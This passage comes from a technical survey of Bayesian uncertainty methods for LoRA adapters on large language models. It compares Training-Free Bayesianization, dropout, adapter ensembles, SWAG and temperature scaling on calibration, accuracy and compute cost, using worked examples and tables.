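where L is the real size. This makes the divergence act at similar speeds on small and large datasets when all of them train for 5,000 steps. For the 640 examples of Winogrande-small, the adjusted size is about 1,265, so the divergence counts half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. For BoolQ's 9,430 examples, it is about 3,640, so the divergence counts 2.6 times as much. Taken alone, the adjustment therefore makes one posterior too cold and the other too warm. The separate optimisers for the two parts of the objective change the balance again, so no single β describes the result.

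BLoB produces a distribution over weights, and predictions averaged over that distribution may be well calibrated. But the width of the distribution depends partly on chosen settings, so its calibration has to be checked on held-out questions before it can be trusted. The same is true of a Laplace approximation whose prior precision was tuned for good predictions.

Users can also change this setting after training to trade accuracy against NLL. Cong and colleagues multiplied IVON's variances by a number between 0 and 1 before drawing the weights. As the number rose, accuracy generally fell and NLL improved. On unfamiliar college-level questions, dividing the variances by five had little effect. Average accuracy rose from 41.8% to 42.9%, a difference small enough to be chance, and the ECE stayed at about 12 points.

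## Adding noise after training, dropout and ensembles

A variational method has to be set up before fine-tuning starts, and a Laplace approximation needs gradients from the training questions. Simpler procedures avoid both requirements and get different weight settings by adding random noise to a finished adapter, switching off random inputs, training several adapters, or saving the weights at several points in one training run. They then average the predictions from these settings, as before.

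### Training-Free Bayesianization

Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) works on an adapter that someone has already trained, and it only needs to run the model forwards. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, keep the trained weights as the mean, fix the shape of the noise in advance, and search for its size. Only the matrix A is random, as in BLoB. The steps are:

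1. Compute the singular value decomposition B = U diag(d) Vᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the layer's output, and the singular values d₁, …, d_r measure how strongly B acts along each.
2. Rewrite the adapter as B′ = U diag(d) and A′ = VᵀA. The product is still BA, so the model is unchanged.
3. Pick a noise level σ and add independent Gaussian noise to A′, with standard deviation σ/dᵢ for the entries of row i.
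4. Compare the loss on a reference dataset with and without the noise.
5. If the difference is within the tolerance, try a larger σ, and otherwise a smaller one, halving the search range each time.

In the main experiments, the reference dataset was 500 training questions, the tolerance was 0.3% of the original NLL, and the search started with a σ range of 0.001 to 0.015 and halved it five times. Every layer used the same σ. The labels were the adapter's own answers before noise was added, so the search did not need the correct answers.

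Suppose the rank is 2, the singular values are 2 and 0.5, and σ = 0.01. The noise on the first row of A′ is 0.01/2 = 0.005, and on the second it is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. B′ then multiplies the first row by 2 and the second by 0.5, so each column of the full matrix W gets noise of 0.01 along both u₁ and u₂, the columns of U. Any other direction in their plane is cos φ u₁ + sin φ u₂, and its variance is 0.01²(cos²φ + sin²φ) = 0.01². The noise is therefore equal in every direction B spans, and zero in all others. In general, each column of W has covariance

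B′ diag(σ²/d₁², …, σ²/d_r²) B′ᵀ = σ²UUᵀ

This also avoids the problem that symmetry causes for other methods. Replacing B and A with BR and R⁻¹A leaves the directions B spans unchanged, so TFB gives the same distribution for every equivalent adapter. If all entries of A received equal noise instead, the distribution would depend on which equivalent adapter was used. In the example, the noise would be 0.02 along u₁ and 0.005 along u₂, and doubling B while halving A would double both.

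### How much the shape of the noise matters

Shi and colleagues compared TFB with constant noise on A and with full-rank noise, which is independent for every entry of W. They searched for σ the same way each time, starting from the means of a BLoB adapter on Llama 3.1 8B. The table averages their results over the usual six question sets.

| | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
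| Means only, no noise | 85.6 | 9.1 | 0.49 |
| Full-rank noise | 85.1 | 5.3 | 0.40 |
| Constant noise on A | 85.1 | 4.7 | 0.39 |
| TFB | 85.8 | 4.4 | 0.39 |

Noise of any of these shapes removes much of the ECE, and the differences between the shapes are much smaller. Constant noise had a slightly lower NLL than TFB on three of the six sets but lost two points of accuracy on Winogrande-medium. BLoB had already trained these means to tolerate noise in A, so the gaps might differ for an ordinary adapter. Full-rank noise is also wasteful, because a matrix of width 4,096 needs 16.8 million random numbers per draw, compared with 32,768 for the rank-8 matrix A.

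### The theorem behind the search

Shi and colleagues prove that the search is equivalent to generalised variational inference, which allows any weight β on the divergence from the prior. If ℓ(σ) is the average NLL with noise level σ, and N is the number of training examples, this means minimising

ℓ(σ) + (β/N) KL(σ)

with β = 1 for the ordinary variational objective. For P noisy weights and a prior of width σₚ,

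KL(σ) = (P/2)(σ²/σₚ² − 1 − ln(σ²/σₚ²))

which falls as σ grows towards σₚ. The largest σ that keeps the loss under a limit is therefore also the one with the smallest divergence.

One direction of the equivalence holds for a loss of any shape. If σ* minimises the objective and the limit is set at ℓ(σ*), the search must return σ*, because a larger σ within the limit would have a smaller divergence and no greater loss, so σ* would not be the minimiser. Users care about the converse, which is that after they fix a tolerance, such as 0.3%, some β gives the same answer. The converse relies on the assumption that the loss is locally convex.

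Shi and colleagues defend convexity by pointing out that a loss is convex around a local minimum, as Laplace approximations also assume. The requirement is actually milder. The noise is symmetric, so any remaining slope at the trained weights cancels on average, and for small σ

ℓ(σ) ≈ ℓ(0) + ½σ²T

where T is the sum of the curvatures in the noisy directions. The adapter need not be at a minimum, as long as T is positive.

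With correct labels on held-out questions, however, T can be negative, because noise can lower an overconfident model's loss. On the Winogrande-small test set, TFB reduced the NLL of an ordinary adapter from 0.88 to 0.68. The published algorithm also checks the absolute change in loss, so on such data it would reject a σ that improves the loss by more than 0.3%. Using the adapter's own answers as labels largely avoids this problem, since noise usually makes the model less confident in them.

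The theorem also centres the prior on the trained weights, although a prior should describe expectations before the data. This does not affect σ, because centring the prior on the pretrained weights would add a term to the divergence that depends on BA and not on σ. Restricting the prior to the directions B spans is a more serious compromise, because training picked those directions. The restriction keeps the divergence finite, which the proof requires.

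A bigger problem is the value of β. For small σ, the approximation above gives

β ≈ 2NΔ/P

where Δ is the permitted rise in the average loss. Rank-8 adapters on the queries and values of Llama 3.1 8B have about 2.1 million entries in their A matrices. If the reference loss is 0.1, then Δ is 0.0003, and with 640 training examples β is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. That is an extraordinarily cold posterior. Setting β to 1 would not help, because a single σ has to cover the few directions that the data determine and the millions that they don't. The objective would probably push σ close to the prior's width and ruin the predictions. So the theorem may well be correct, but it is no reason to believe that 0.3% gives the right amount of uncertainty.

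### How much the data shape a one-number posterior

The standard deviation σ of a weight posterior should shrink roughly as 1/√N as the number of training examples N grows. BoolQ has about 15 times as many training questions as Winogrande-small, so its σ should be about a quarter as large. For ordinary adapters, the search found 0.0041 on BoolQ and 0.0045 on Winogrande-small, which differ by one step of the search grid. Across six datasets and three kinds of adapter, σ stayed between 0.0032 and 0.0063. Increasing the reference dataset from 100 to 2,000 questions made no clear difference on ARC-Easy. The search doesn't account for the number of examples because its tolerance applies to the average loss.

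The data still shape the posterior through the trained means and the directions of B, but σ measures how much noise the adapter tolerates, not how uncertain the weights remain given the data. For an input h, the noise in a layer's output has standard deviation σ‖h‖ in each direction B spans. This noise depends on the length of h and not on whether the training questions had similar features, whereas a Laplace approximation has more variance in unfamiliar directions. TFB can make a model less certain on unfamiliar questions, but only if the rest of the network is more sensitive to noise on those questions.

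Shi and colleagues tried TFB on a small network fitted to 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, and the predictions spread out for inputs beyond the range of the data. This is weak evidence, because those inputs were also the largest, and a large input multiplies any noise in the weights.

The stopping rule affects the result more than the dataset does. On ordinary adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, the average ECE fell from 12.1 points to 9.1 with the 0.3% limit on NLL, and to 6.8 when Shi and colleagues instead allowed 1% of the answers to change. On Llama 2 7B, they set the NLL tolerance to 0.5% or 1%, depending on how overfitted the adapter was. They recommend trying TFB before more demanding methods, which is sensible because it takes little work, but the tolerance is best treated as a calibration setting and checked on held-out questions.

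### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random share of a layer's inputs to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. Software normally turns it off for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the model several times and averages the probabilities. With LoRA, dropout usually affects only the adapter's input:

output = W₀h + BA(m ∘ h)/(1 − p)

where p is the dropout rate and m is a random vector of zeros and ones. Zeroing an input has the same effect as zeroing the matching column of A, so every run uses a different A.

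Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued in 2016 that training with dropout is approximately variational inference, with a distribution in which weights are randomly present or absent. Monte Carlo dropout is therefore treated as sampling from an approximate posterior. The width of that posterior depends mainly on the dropout rate p, which the user sets and which does not change with the amount of data.

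Dropout on adapters tends to have a small effect. With p = 0.1, the standard deviation of one input's contribution is a third of its size. If 4,096 inputs contribute equally and in the same direction, these variations mostly cancel and the total varies by only about 0.5%, though it varies more if the contributions partly offset each other. The pretrained part, W₀h, doesn't vary within the layer.

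Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, found that five dropout runs were only marginally better than a single prediction. Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, used 15 runs and found no improvement. Dropout did better, performing about as well as BLoB, when Samplawski and colleagues used uncertainty to choose which examples to label next.

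### Ensembles of adapters

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several adapters trained separately on the same frozen model. Wang and colleagues mostly used five adapters on LLaMA 13B, each with a different random starting A and a different order of training questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, either source of randomness alone made the ensemble useful, but the order of the data contributed more. In networks trained from scratch, the initial weights usually matter most, but LoRA adapters all start out identical to the pretrained model because B starts at zero.

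Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, explain why this counts as an approximate posterior. They take q to be a sum of very narrow peaks, one at each adapter's weights, with a prior centred on the pretrained model. The variational objective then splits into a separate training loss for each adapter, plus the penalty

(λ/2)‖BA‖²

The distribution is over the full matrix W₀ + BA, so equivalent pairs of A and B count as the same solution.

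However, nothing in this objective pushes the adapters apart. In the earlier one-weight example, the posterior has a single peak at 1.24 and a variance of about 0.37, but every member of an ensemble would converge to 1.24, leaving no spread. An ensemble can represent uncertainty between distinct solutions but not the uncertainty around each one, while TFB and Laplace approximations do the opposite. An ensemble also weights its members equally, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds each of them. Samplawski and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe ensembles as, in principle, samples from the true posterior.

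Wang and colleagues found that ensembles usually improved accuracy and calibration, but did not stop NLL from rising during long training. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with 411 training examples, the ensemble was right 41% of the time and had an NLL of 4.04, worse than the 1.39 from giving all four options equal probability. Very strong weight decay on B prevented the rise, and combining it with an ensemble gave the best NLL. Other ways of restraining the adapters, such as stopping early or penalising departures from the pretrained model's predictions, could make the ensemble's members so similar that combining them no longer helped.

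The gains also vary between studies. Balabanov and Linander found that using five adapters on Mistral 7B clearly reduced overfitting on CommonsenseQA but made no significant difference on two MMLU subsets, compared with a single adapter. They attribute the MMLU result to the small training sets, but Wang and colleagues used sets of about the same size. Wang's group also trained for 20 passes instead of 10, with a learning rate at least ten times as high, so perhaps their adapters had more opportunity to diverge.

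Researchers often measure disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. For the earlier pair of draws with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49, and for the pair that agreed on 0.5 it is zero. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) applies this measure to every token of generated code, using several adapters on one base model.

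Mutual information does not reliably identify unfamiliar questions. Balabanov and Linander trained an ensemble on MMLU's science and mathematics questions, and its members disagreed more on held-out science and mathematics questions than on social science and CommonsenseQA questions.

### Stochastic weight averaging

A single training run also passes through many weight settings. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) continues training at a fairly high learning rate, saves the weights at intervals, typically once per pass over the data, and averages them. SWAG, the Gaussian version, also uses the saved weights to estimate a covariance:

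Σ = ½(Σ_diag + D̂D̂ᵀ/(K − 1))

Σ_diag holds the variance of each weight, and the columns of D̂ are the last K saved settings minus the running average. The second term lets weights vary together without storing a full covariance matrix. Onal and colleagues applied this to LoRA adapters on Llama 2 7B and drew 15 settings from the Gaussian for each prediction.

During training, random batches keep pushing the weights away from the minimum while the slope of the loss pulls them back. For one weight with curvature c, learning rate η and gradient noise of variance s², the variance settles near ηs²/(2c). Ignoring the prior, the posterior variance is 1/(Nc), where N is the number of training examples. Both variances are smaller where the loss curves more sharply, which is the argument for treating SWAG's distribution as a posterior. But doubling the learning rate doubles SWAG's variance without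 changing the true posterior, so the width again depends on a training setting.

The table averages the results of Onal and colleagues over OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and the two ARC sets. The "Multi" versions combine five separate runs.

| | Accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 72.6 | 0.80 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.7 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble of five | 72.5 | 0.77 |
| SWA | 76.1 | 1.21 |
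| SWAG | 75.5 | 0.78 |
| MultiSWA | 78.3 | 0.89 |
| MultiSWAG | 78.1 | 0.63 |

Averaging the weights raised accuracy but made the NLL much worse. Sampling weights from the Gaussian improved the NLL again but slightly lowered accuracy. MultiSWAG, which has spread both within and between solutions, had the best NLL. (MultiSWA's NLL on OpenBookQA is identical to SWA's, which may be a copying error.) Some of the accuracy gain could come from further training. The single adapter scored only 57.8% on ARC-Challenge, whereas Laplace-LoRA, which hardly changes accuracy, reached 65.3% on the same model. If the single adapters were undertrained, that could also explain why an ordinary ensemble of them helped so little.

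### Why adapters on one base may agree too much

All these methods keep the same pretrained weights, so a mistake in the base model can appear in every draw. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much of a model's error shows up as disagreement between ensemble members. It defines an ensemble's spread as the average loss of its members minus the loss of their pooled prediction. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 1.5, the members average 2.0 and the pooled prediction has a loss of 1.9. The spread is 0.1, a fifth of the members' avoidable loss of 0.5. The other 0.4 remains after pooling and includes errors that all the members share, which disagreement cannot detect.

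In their experiments, the spread shrank as a power law as models shared a larger fraction of their training before branching. LoRA adapters share all of the pretraining, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues infer that ensembles of them are much less diverse than ensembles of independently trained models. They expect the same limitation for SWAG and other methods that explore the region around one solution. Adapters also tend to stay close to the pretrained model. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) relies on this closeness to approximate the adapters' effect with a first-order expansion.

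Their experiments are about predicting general text, where most of what a model knows comes from pretraining. Someone who fine-tunes on 640 questions may mainly want to know what those questions left uncertain, and adapters that share a base model can disagree about that. When the adapters agree, though, their agreement is still poor evidence that the base model's own knowledge is right.

Training choices can make adapters more diverse. *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of agricultural image segmentation, compares LoRA ensembles with ensembles that train all the weights. At first, the LoRA members were less diverse by every measure. A cosine learning-rate schedule increased their diversity. With data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images) added, they had higher mutual information than the fully trained members. Augmentation is harder with text, because a small change to a question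 can change its answer.

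## What it costs to fit, store and use a weight posterior

Fitting a weight posterior to an adapter usually takes little more computation than training the adapter, and storing the posterior takes a few megabytes. Most of the computation comes at prediction, because many of the methods run the model ten times for every question.

The table lists measurements of fitting and prediction from four studies. Yang and colleagues timed the fitting of Laplace-LoRA. Shi and colleagues timed the fitting of BLoB and TFB, and prediction with TFB. Lin and colleagues compared their own method, Bayesian-LoRA, with several others on Winogrande-medium. Samplawski and colleagues measured prediction with Qwen3 models. Multiples such as 1.23× are relative to either ordinary LoRA training or one run of the model with an ordinary LoRA adapter.

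| Method and stage | Model | Hardware | Task | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA, training and fitting | Llama 2 7B | University of Bristol cluster | Winogrande-small | 8,442 s (LoRA 8,287 s) | 8.43 GB (LoRA 8.34 GB) |
| BLoB, training | Llama 3.1 8B | One A100 | Six question sets | 1.08–1.21× | 1.00–1.11× |
| TFB, search only | Llama 3.1 8B | One A100 | Winogrande-small | 1,203 s (3.56×) | 0.80× |
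| TFB, search only | Llama 3.1 8B | One A100 | BoolQ | 1,452 s (0.22×) | 0.55× |
| Bayesian-LoRA, training | Llama 2 7B | Same for all methods | Winogrande-medium | 1.23× | 1.003× |
| Ordinary adapter, prediction | Llama 3.1 8B | A100 (assumed) | Six sets combined | 118 s | – |
| TFB, 10 draws | Llama 3.1 8B | A100 (assumed) | Six sets combined | 1,114 s (9.4×) | – |
| TFB, last layer only, 10 draws | Llama 3.1 8B | A100 (assumed) | Six sets combined | 182 s (1.5×) | – |
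| BLoB, 4 draws | Llama 2 7B | Same for all methods | Winogrande-medium | 6.3× | – |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 draws | Llama 2 7B | Same for all methods | Winogrande-medium | 2.79× | – |
| Laplace-LoRA, prediction | Llama 2 7B | Same for all methods | Winogrande-medium | 4.36× | – |
| Sampling methods, 10 draws | Qwen3, 0.6B–14B | RTX 6000 or A100 | Winogrande | Much slower than one run | Same as one run |
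| Laplace-LoRA, prediction | Qwen3, 0.6B–14B | RTX 6000 or A100 | Winogrande | Slower than one run | Far above all others |

The ratios are easier to compare across studies than the times in seconds, because Yang's group trained for 10,000 steps on Winogrande-small and Shi's for about 800. The memory figures also depend on how each group stored the base model. Llama 2 7B takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so a total of 8.34 GB is possible only if the weights were compressed to about one byte each. Keeping the weights at 16 bits would require several gigabytes more.

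### Fitting

Laplace-LoRA's overhead was 155 seconds, or 1.9%, on Winogrande-small and ranged from 1.8% to 13.6% on the other five question sets. These figures overstate the overhead of a single fit, because Yang and colleagues computed the curvature ten times during each run, once every 1,000 steps. Computing it once at the end should add about 1%.

However, the timings look approximate. The extra time is 155 seconds for both Winogrande sets and 641 seconds for both ARC sets, even though the larger set in each pair has at least twice as many questions. That is hard to explain if the calculation covers every training question. Lin and colleagues measured an overhead of about 12% on Winogrande-medium, which is still small but higher than the 1.8% in Yang's table.

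BLoB trains once, like LoRA, and its overhead comes from drawing noise and updating the spreads. Bayesian-LoRA also runs a normalising flow, which probably accounts for part of its larger overhead. Lin's comparison lists dropout at four times LoRA's training time, which is puzzling because Monte Carlo dropout needs only one ordinary training run. An ensemble of ten adapters takes ten times as long to train as a single adapter, but training them one after another keeps peak memory the same as for one.

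TFB's search takes about the same time on most datasets, because it always uses 500 questions and at most five rounds. It takes longer than LoRA training on Winogrande-small (338 seconds) but less time than LoRA training on BoolQ (6,489 seconds). The search computes no gradients, which leaves memory for larger batches, and these make it faster. With batches of 12 instead of 4, it took 446 seconds on Winogrande-small and 908 on BoolQ.

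Shi and colleagues describe TFB as up to five times faster than BLoB, but that figure excludes training the adapter that TFB starts from. With that training included, BLoB is faster on five of the six datasets, all except OpenBookQA. On BoolQ, for example, TFB takes 7,397 seconds even with the larger batches, and BLoB takes 7,251. TFB is still faster for someone who already has a trained adapter. Shi and colleagues also point out that the timings for the other methods exclude tuning. Training BLoB with five different priors on Winogrande-small would take 1,855 seconds, while LoRA training and TFB's slower search together take 1,541.

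### Storage

A rank-8 adapter on the queries and values of Llama 2 7B has 4.2 million weights, or 17 MB at four bytes each. BLoB adds a spread for every entry of A, which takes another 8 MB. Laplace-LoRA's compressed curvature takes about 21 MB. TFB needs to store only σ, because the software can recompute the singular values of B from the adapter. An ensemble of ten adapters takes 168 MB.

All of these are small compared with the 14 GB base model, but their size starts to matter when one base model serves many customers, each with their own adapter. A thousand ordinary adapters take up 17 GB, and a thousand ensembles of ten take up 168 GB, more than one 80 GB GPU can hold.

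An ordinary LoRA adapter can be added to the base weights once, after which the model runs as fast as it did before fine-tuning. If the adapter's weights are drawn from a posterior, the sum would have to be recomputed for every draw, so it is simpler to keep the adapter separate and accept a slightly slower run.

### Ten draws, ten runs

The first random adapter changes the input to every later layer, so almost nothing from one draw can be reused in the next. In Shi's timings, ten draws took 9.4 times as long as one run with the ordinary adapter. The number of random weights hardly affects the time, because running the base model takes nearly all of it. Samplawski and colleagues found that all the sampling methods were much slower than a point estimate and that none was significantly faster than the others. ScalaBL, with eight random numbers per layer, therefore saves almost no time over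 BLoB at this stage.

Implementation can still greatly affect running time. Four separate runs should take about four times as long as one, but Lin and colleagues found that four draws took 6.3 times as long as one run for BLoB and 2.79 times for Bayesian-LoRA. BLoB's code probably spends a good deal of time generating noise, while Bayesian-LoRA's may process several draws together.

Processing draws together can return an answer sooner on a GPU with spare capacity, but it uses more memory, and on a fully loaded GPU it takes about as much total computation as running them one at a time. The sampling methods in the Qwen3 tests needed no more memory than a single adapter because they ran their draws one at a time.

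### Why Laplace needs memory at prediction

Laplace-LoRA was the exception in those tests. It needed far more memory than any other method with batches of four Winogrande questions, and the gap widened as the models grew. Yang and colleagues had reported that it needed only 1–5% more memory than LoRA.

The two results concern different stages. Yang's figure covers training and fitting, when ordinary LoRA also computes gradients and has to keep the intermediate results of every layer. At prediction, the other methods need no gradients and can discard those results as they go. Laplace-LoRA still needs the Jacobian, which holds the gradient of every answer's logit with respect to every adapter weight. For 6 million adapter weights and four answer options, the Jacobian takes up

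6,000,000 × 4 × 4 bytes = 96 MB

for each question.

That alone doesn't explain the gap. Four Winogrande questions with two options each would need 192 MB for an adapter of this size, which is small next to a model of several gigabytes. The intermediate results kept for the backward pass probably take up more, especially if the code differentiates all the outputs at once and so holds several sets of intermediate gradients. If so, better software could avoid much of the extra memory use.

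Yang's formula for the posterior covariance suggests that the software doesn't need to store the full gradient g of each option's logit. For each adapter matrix, prediction uses g only in dot products with the other options' gradients and in Uᵀg, which has 80 entries. The software can compute these numbers for each matrix and then discard that matrix's gradients, which cuts storage per four-option question from 96 MB to about 160 KB.

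The same saving helps when tuning the prior precision λ on held-out data, because Yang's algorithm computes all the Jacobians for that data in advance. For a held-out fifth of OpenBookQA's training set (991 questions), the full Jacobians would take up about 95 GB. The reduced version takes up about 160 MB and does not depend on λ.

The time is harder to reduce. Each option needs its own backward pass, which takes at least as long as a forward pass. Two options therefore take at least as long as three forward passes, roughly in line with Lin's measurement of 4.36×, and four options would take at least as long as five.

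### The cost of open-ended text

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so when it writes text, the Jacobian for a single step would take up

6,000,000 × 32,000 × 4 bytes = 768 GB

or nearly ten 80 GB GPUs. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, which would make it 3.1 terabytes for an adapter of the same size. Reducing the gradients as they arrive solves the memory problem but still leaves 32,000 backward passes for every token written. Laplace-LoRA's standard way of predicting is therefore practical only when the possible answers are few.

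The Jacobian can be made smaller by computing gradients for only the most probable tokens. With 20 tokens, it shrinks to 480 MB, but running 20 backward passes for each generated token is still slow. The method also treats the logits of all other tokens as certain.

Another option is to draw a change in the weights, δ, from the posterior and compute the product J(x)δ, which is the linearised change in every logit. Automatic differentiation can do this without forming J(x), using roughly the compute of one extra forward pass per draw. Ten draws then take about as much compute as they do for BLoB or TFB, so Laplace loses its advantage of not having to rerun the network.

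Sampling methods need extra memory to generate more than one token. A model normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, which takes about half a megabyte per token for Llama 2 7B at 16 bits. Each draw of the adapter produces different keys and values, so averaging ten draws at every step of a 2,000-token text takes about 10 GB instead of 1 GB, as well as ten times the computation. The finding that sampling needs no extra memory holds for one-token answers, because each draw can be discarded after its single prediction.

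### Predicting with the mean

The simplest way to avoid the extra computation of sampling is to use only the posterior mean, which can be added to the base weights like an ordinary adapter. This makes sense for variational methods, since training with noise also improves the mean. For Laplace-LoRA and TFB, the mean is the original adapter, so using it alone would give the same predictions as before the method was applied.

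Using only the mean of BLoB's posterior keeps about half of the method's improvement in ECE on familiar questions, and also loses a considerable part of it on unfamiliar ones. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA and tested it on other subjects. On college chemistry, the ECE was 26.7 points with the mean and 16.7 with ten draws from the posterior. On ARC-Challenge, it was 11.2 with the mean and 5.6 with ten draws. The mean also gives no measure of epistemic uncertainty.

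### Using fewer draws

Suppose an answer's probability averages p over the posterior, with variance v between draws. The standard error of an average over S draws is √(v/S). The noise also raises the NLL, because underestimating a probability costs more than overestimating it by the same amount saves. When the noise is small, the expected increase is about

v / (2Sp²)

With p = 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 between draws, this is 0.041 for one draw, 0.020 for two and 0.004 for ten. Most of the benefit comes from the first few draws. Shi's group tried up to 160 draws on Winogrande-small and found only a mild improvement beyond ten. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, Lin and colleagues reduced the test NLL from 1.71 to 1.66 by using two draws instead of one.

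Individual questions need more draws than these averages suggest. With ten draws, the probability in the example still has a standard error of 0.06. If a system sends every answer below 70% confidence to a person, the random draws could determine whether an answer near that threshold gets sent.

An operator could also run the model with the mean weights first and sample other weights only when its confidence is low. If a fifth of questions need ten draws, the average falls from ten runs per question to three. But fine-tuned models make many of their mistakes with high confidence, and this rule would never draw samples for those questions.

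### Sampling only the late layers

If only the later layers are random, the earlier ones need to run just once. With a fraction f of the model's computation in the random part, S draws cost

1 + (S − 1)f

runs. Making the last quarter of the layers random and taking ten draws costs 3.25 runs instead of ten. The price is ignoring uncertainty in the earlier layers, which several of the experiments on choosing the uncertain part found to be important.

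Shi and colleagues also tested TFB with noise in the last layer only, using the noise level their search had found for the whole adapter. On the six question sets combined, the ordinary adapter had an ECE of 4.7 points. Ten draws of the whole adapter cut it to 1.05, ten draws of the last layer to 1.14, and 100 draws of the last layer to 0.92. This is an easier test than Winogrande-small, because the combined training set has over 20,000 questions and the ordinary adapter was already fairly well calibrated.

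The last-layer version could probably be faster still. Going from 10 draws to 100 added 742 seconds, or about 8 seconds per draw, which is 7% of a full run. That is close to the output matrix's 6.5% share of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B, so the code probably recomputes the logits of all 128,000 tokens for each draw. The task has only seven possible answers, and computing just those seven logits would make extra draws take almost no time.

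### Distilling the average into one model

Distillation trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the averaged predictions of the first, the teacher. The teacher answers a set of questions with ten draws each and saves the average probabilities p̄. The student, which can be another adapter on the same base model, then learns by minimising

−Σ_y p̄(y | x) ln p_student(y | x)

over those questions. They need no correct answers, so an operator can use real questions from users. Afterwards, the student needs one run per question.

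The draws may agree and be confident on almost all questions in the teacher's own training set, and a student trained on those predictions would learn to be overconfident again. The student also copies any miscalibration in the teacher.

An ordinary student learns the average but not how much the draws disagreed. Evidential distillation, which researchers applied to language models in 2025, keeps some of this information. Its student returns the parameters α₁, …, α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of K probabilities that add up to one. If α₀ is the sum of the parameters, option k has

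mean mₖ = αₖ/α₀ and variance mₖ(1 − mₖ)/(α₀ + 1)

A large α₀ means the draws nearly agreed. Suppose an answer has probability 0.55 under one draw and 0.45 under another. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.0025, which corresponds to α₀ = 99. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 instead, the mean is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.2025, so α₀ is about 0.23.

The Dirichlet distribution has only one number, α₀, for the overall spread, so it cannot represent draws that agree about the probability of one option but disagree about how to divide the remainder among the others. A more serious limitation is that the student is itself a point estimate. When a question is unlike any in the distillation set, the student's α₀ may understate how much the teacher's draws would have disagreed.

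### A budget for a million questions a day

The table gives a rough budget based on Shi's timings. If those timings cover all 7,173 questions in the combined test set on one A100, the ordinary adapter takes 16 milliseconds per question and ten draws of TFB take 155 milliseconds. BLoB should take about as long as TFB because it draws the same kind of noise. The table's figure for Laplace-LoRA is the ordinary adapter's time multiplied by Lin's ratio of 4.36, which came from two-option questions and is probably too low for questions with more options. The price of $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption.

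| Method | GPU-hours per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 4.6 | $9 |
| TFB, last layer only, 10 draws | 7.0 | $14 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 20 | $40 |
| TFB or BLoB, 10 draws | 43 | $86 |

Running a variational method's posterior mean or a distilled student would take the same compute as running the ordinary adapter. If traffic were perfectly even, one GPU could handle any of the first three methods, but ten full draws would need two.

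At this volume, the time spent on fitting is negligible. BLoB added 762 seconds to training on BoolQ, and sampling adds 0.14 seconds per question, so after about 5,500 questions sampling has added more time than training did. Distillation also quickly saves more time than it takes. Sampling ten predictions for each of 10,000 questions takes 26 minutes, and training the student takes another 1.8 hours if it takes as long as LoRA did on BoolQ. The student then saves about 38 GPU-hours a day, though the operator has to repeat the process whenever the teacher changes.

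At 10,000 questions a day, ten draws per question would add only 23 minutes of daily GPU time, which costs about 80 cents. An operator with that little traffic has hardly any reason to accept the losses that come with the shortcuts.

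## Cheaper methods that leave the weights fixed

Averaging over a weight posterior usually takes several runs of the model per question, and fitting the posterior requires access to the weights. Other methods get a confidence score from one fixed set of weights, usually with less work. Two of them work for customers of a closed model because they need only the model's text output: asking the model how confident it is, and sampling several answers to see how often they agree.

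| Method | Labelled answers needed | Access needed | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A few hundred | Logits or token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | None | Text | A few more tokens |
| Answer agreement, semantic entropy | None | Text | Several more answers |
| Linear probe | A few hundred | Hidden states | One dot product |
| Trained self-assessment | Thousands | Training the model | A few more tokens, or a short written analysis |

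Trained self-assessment does change the weights, but it ends with one new setting instead of a distribution.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same positive number T before the softmax:

p_T(k) = exp(z_k/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the logits of two options differ by 4, the model gives the higher one a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. Dividing the logits by T = 2.5 shrinks the gap to 1.6 and the probability to 83%. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one has the same effect, so anyone who can see the probabilities of all the options doesn't need the logits.

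To fit T, a user runs the model once on held-out labelled questions, saves the logits and picks the T with the lowest NLL. Suppose every question has a gap of 4 and the model gets 83% of them right. The best T makes the confidence 83%, so it is 4/ln(0.83/0.17) ≈ 2.5, and the NLL falls from 0.70 to 0.46. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so any standard optimiser can find the minimum. If the model gets every held-out question right, which can easily happen by luck when the set is small, the NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted model ends up more confident than before. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

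Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the chosen answer and the accuracy never change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. Matrix scaling, for example, fits 20 numbers for a four-option question and can change which option scores highest.

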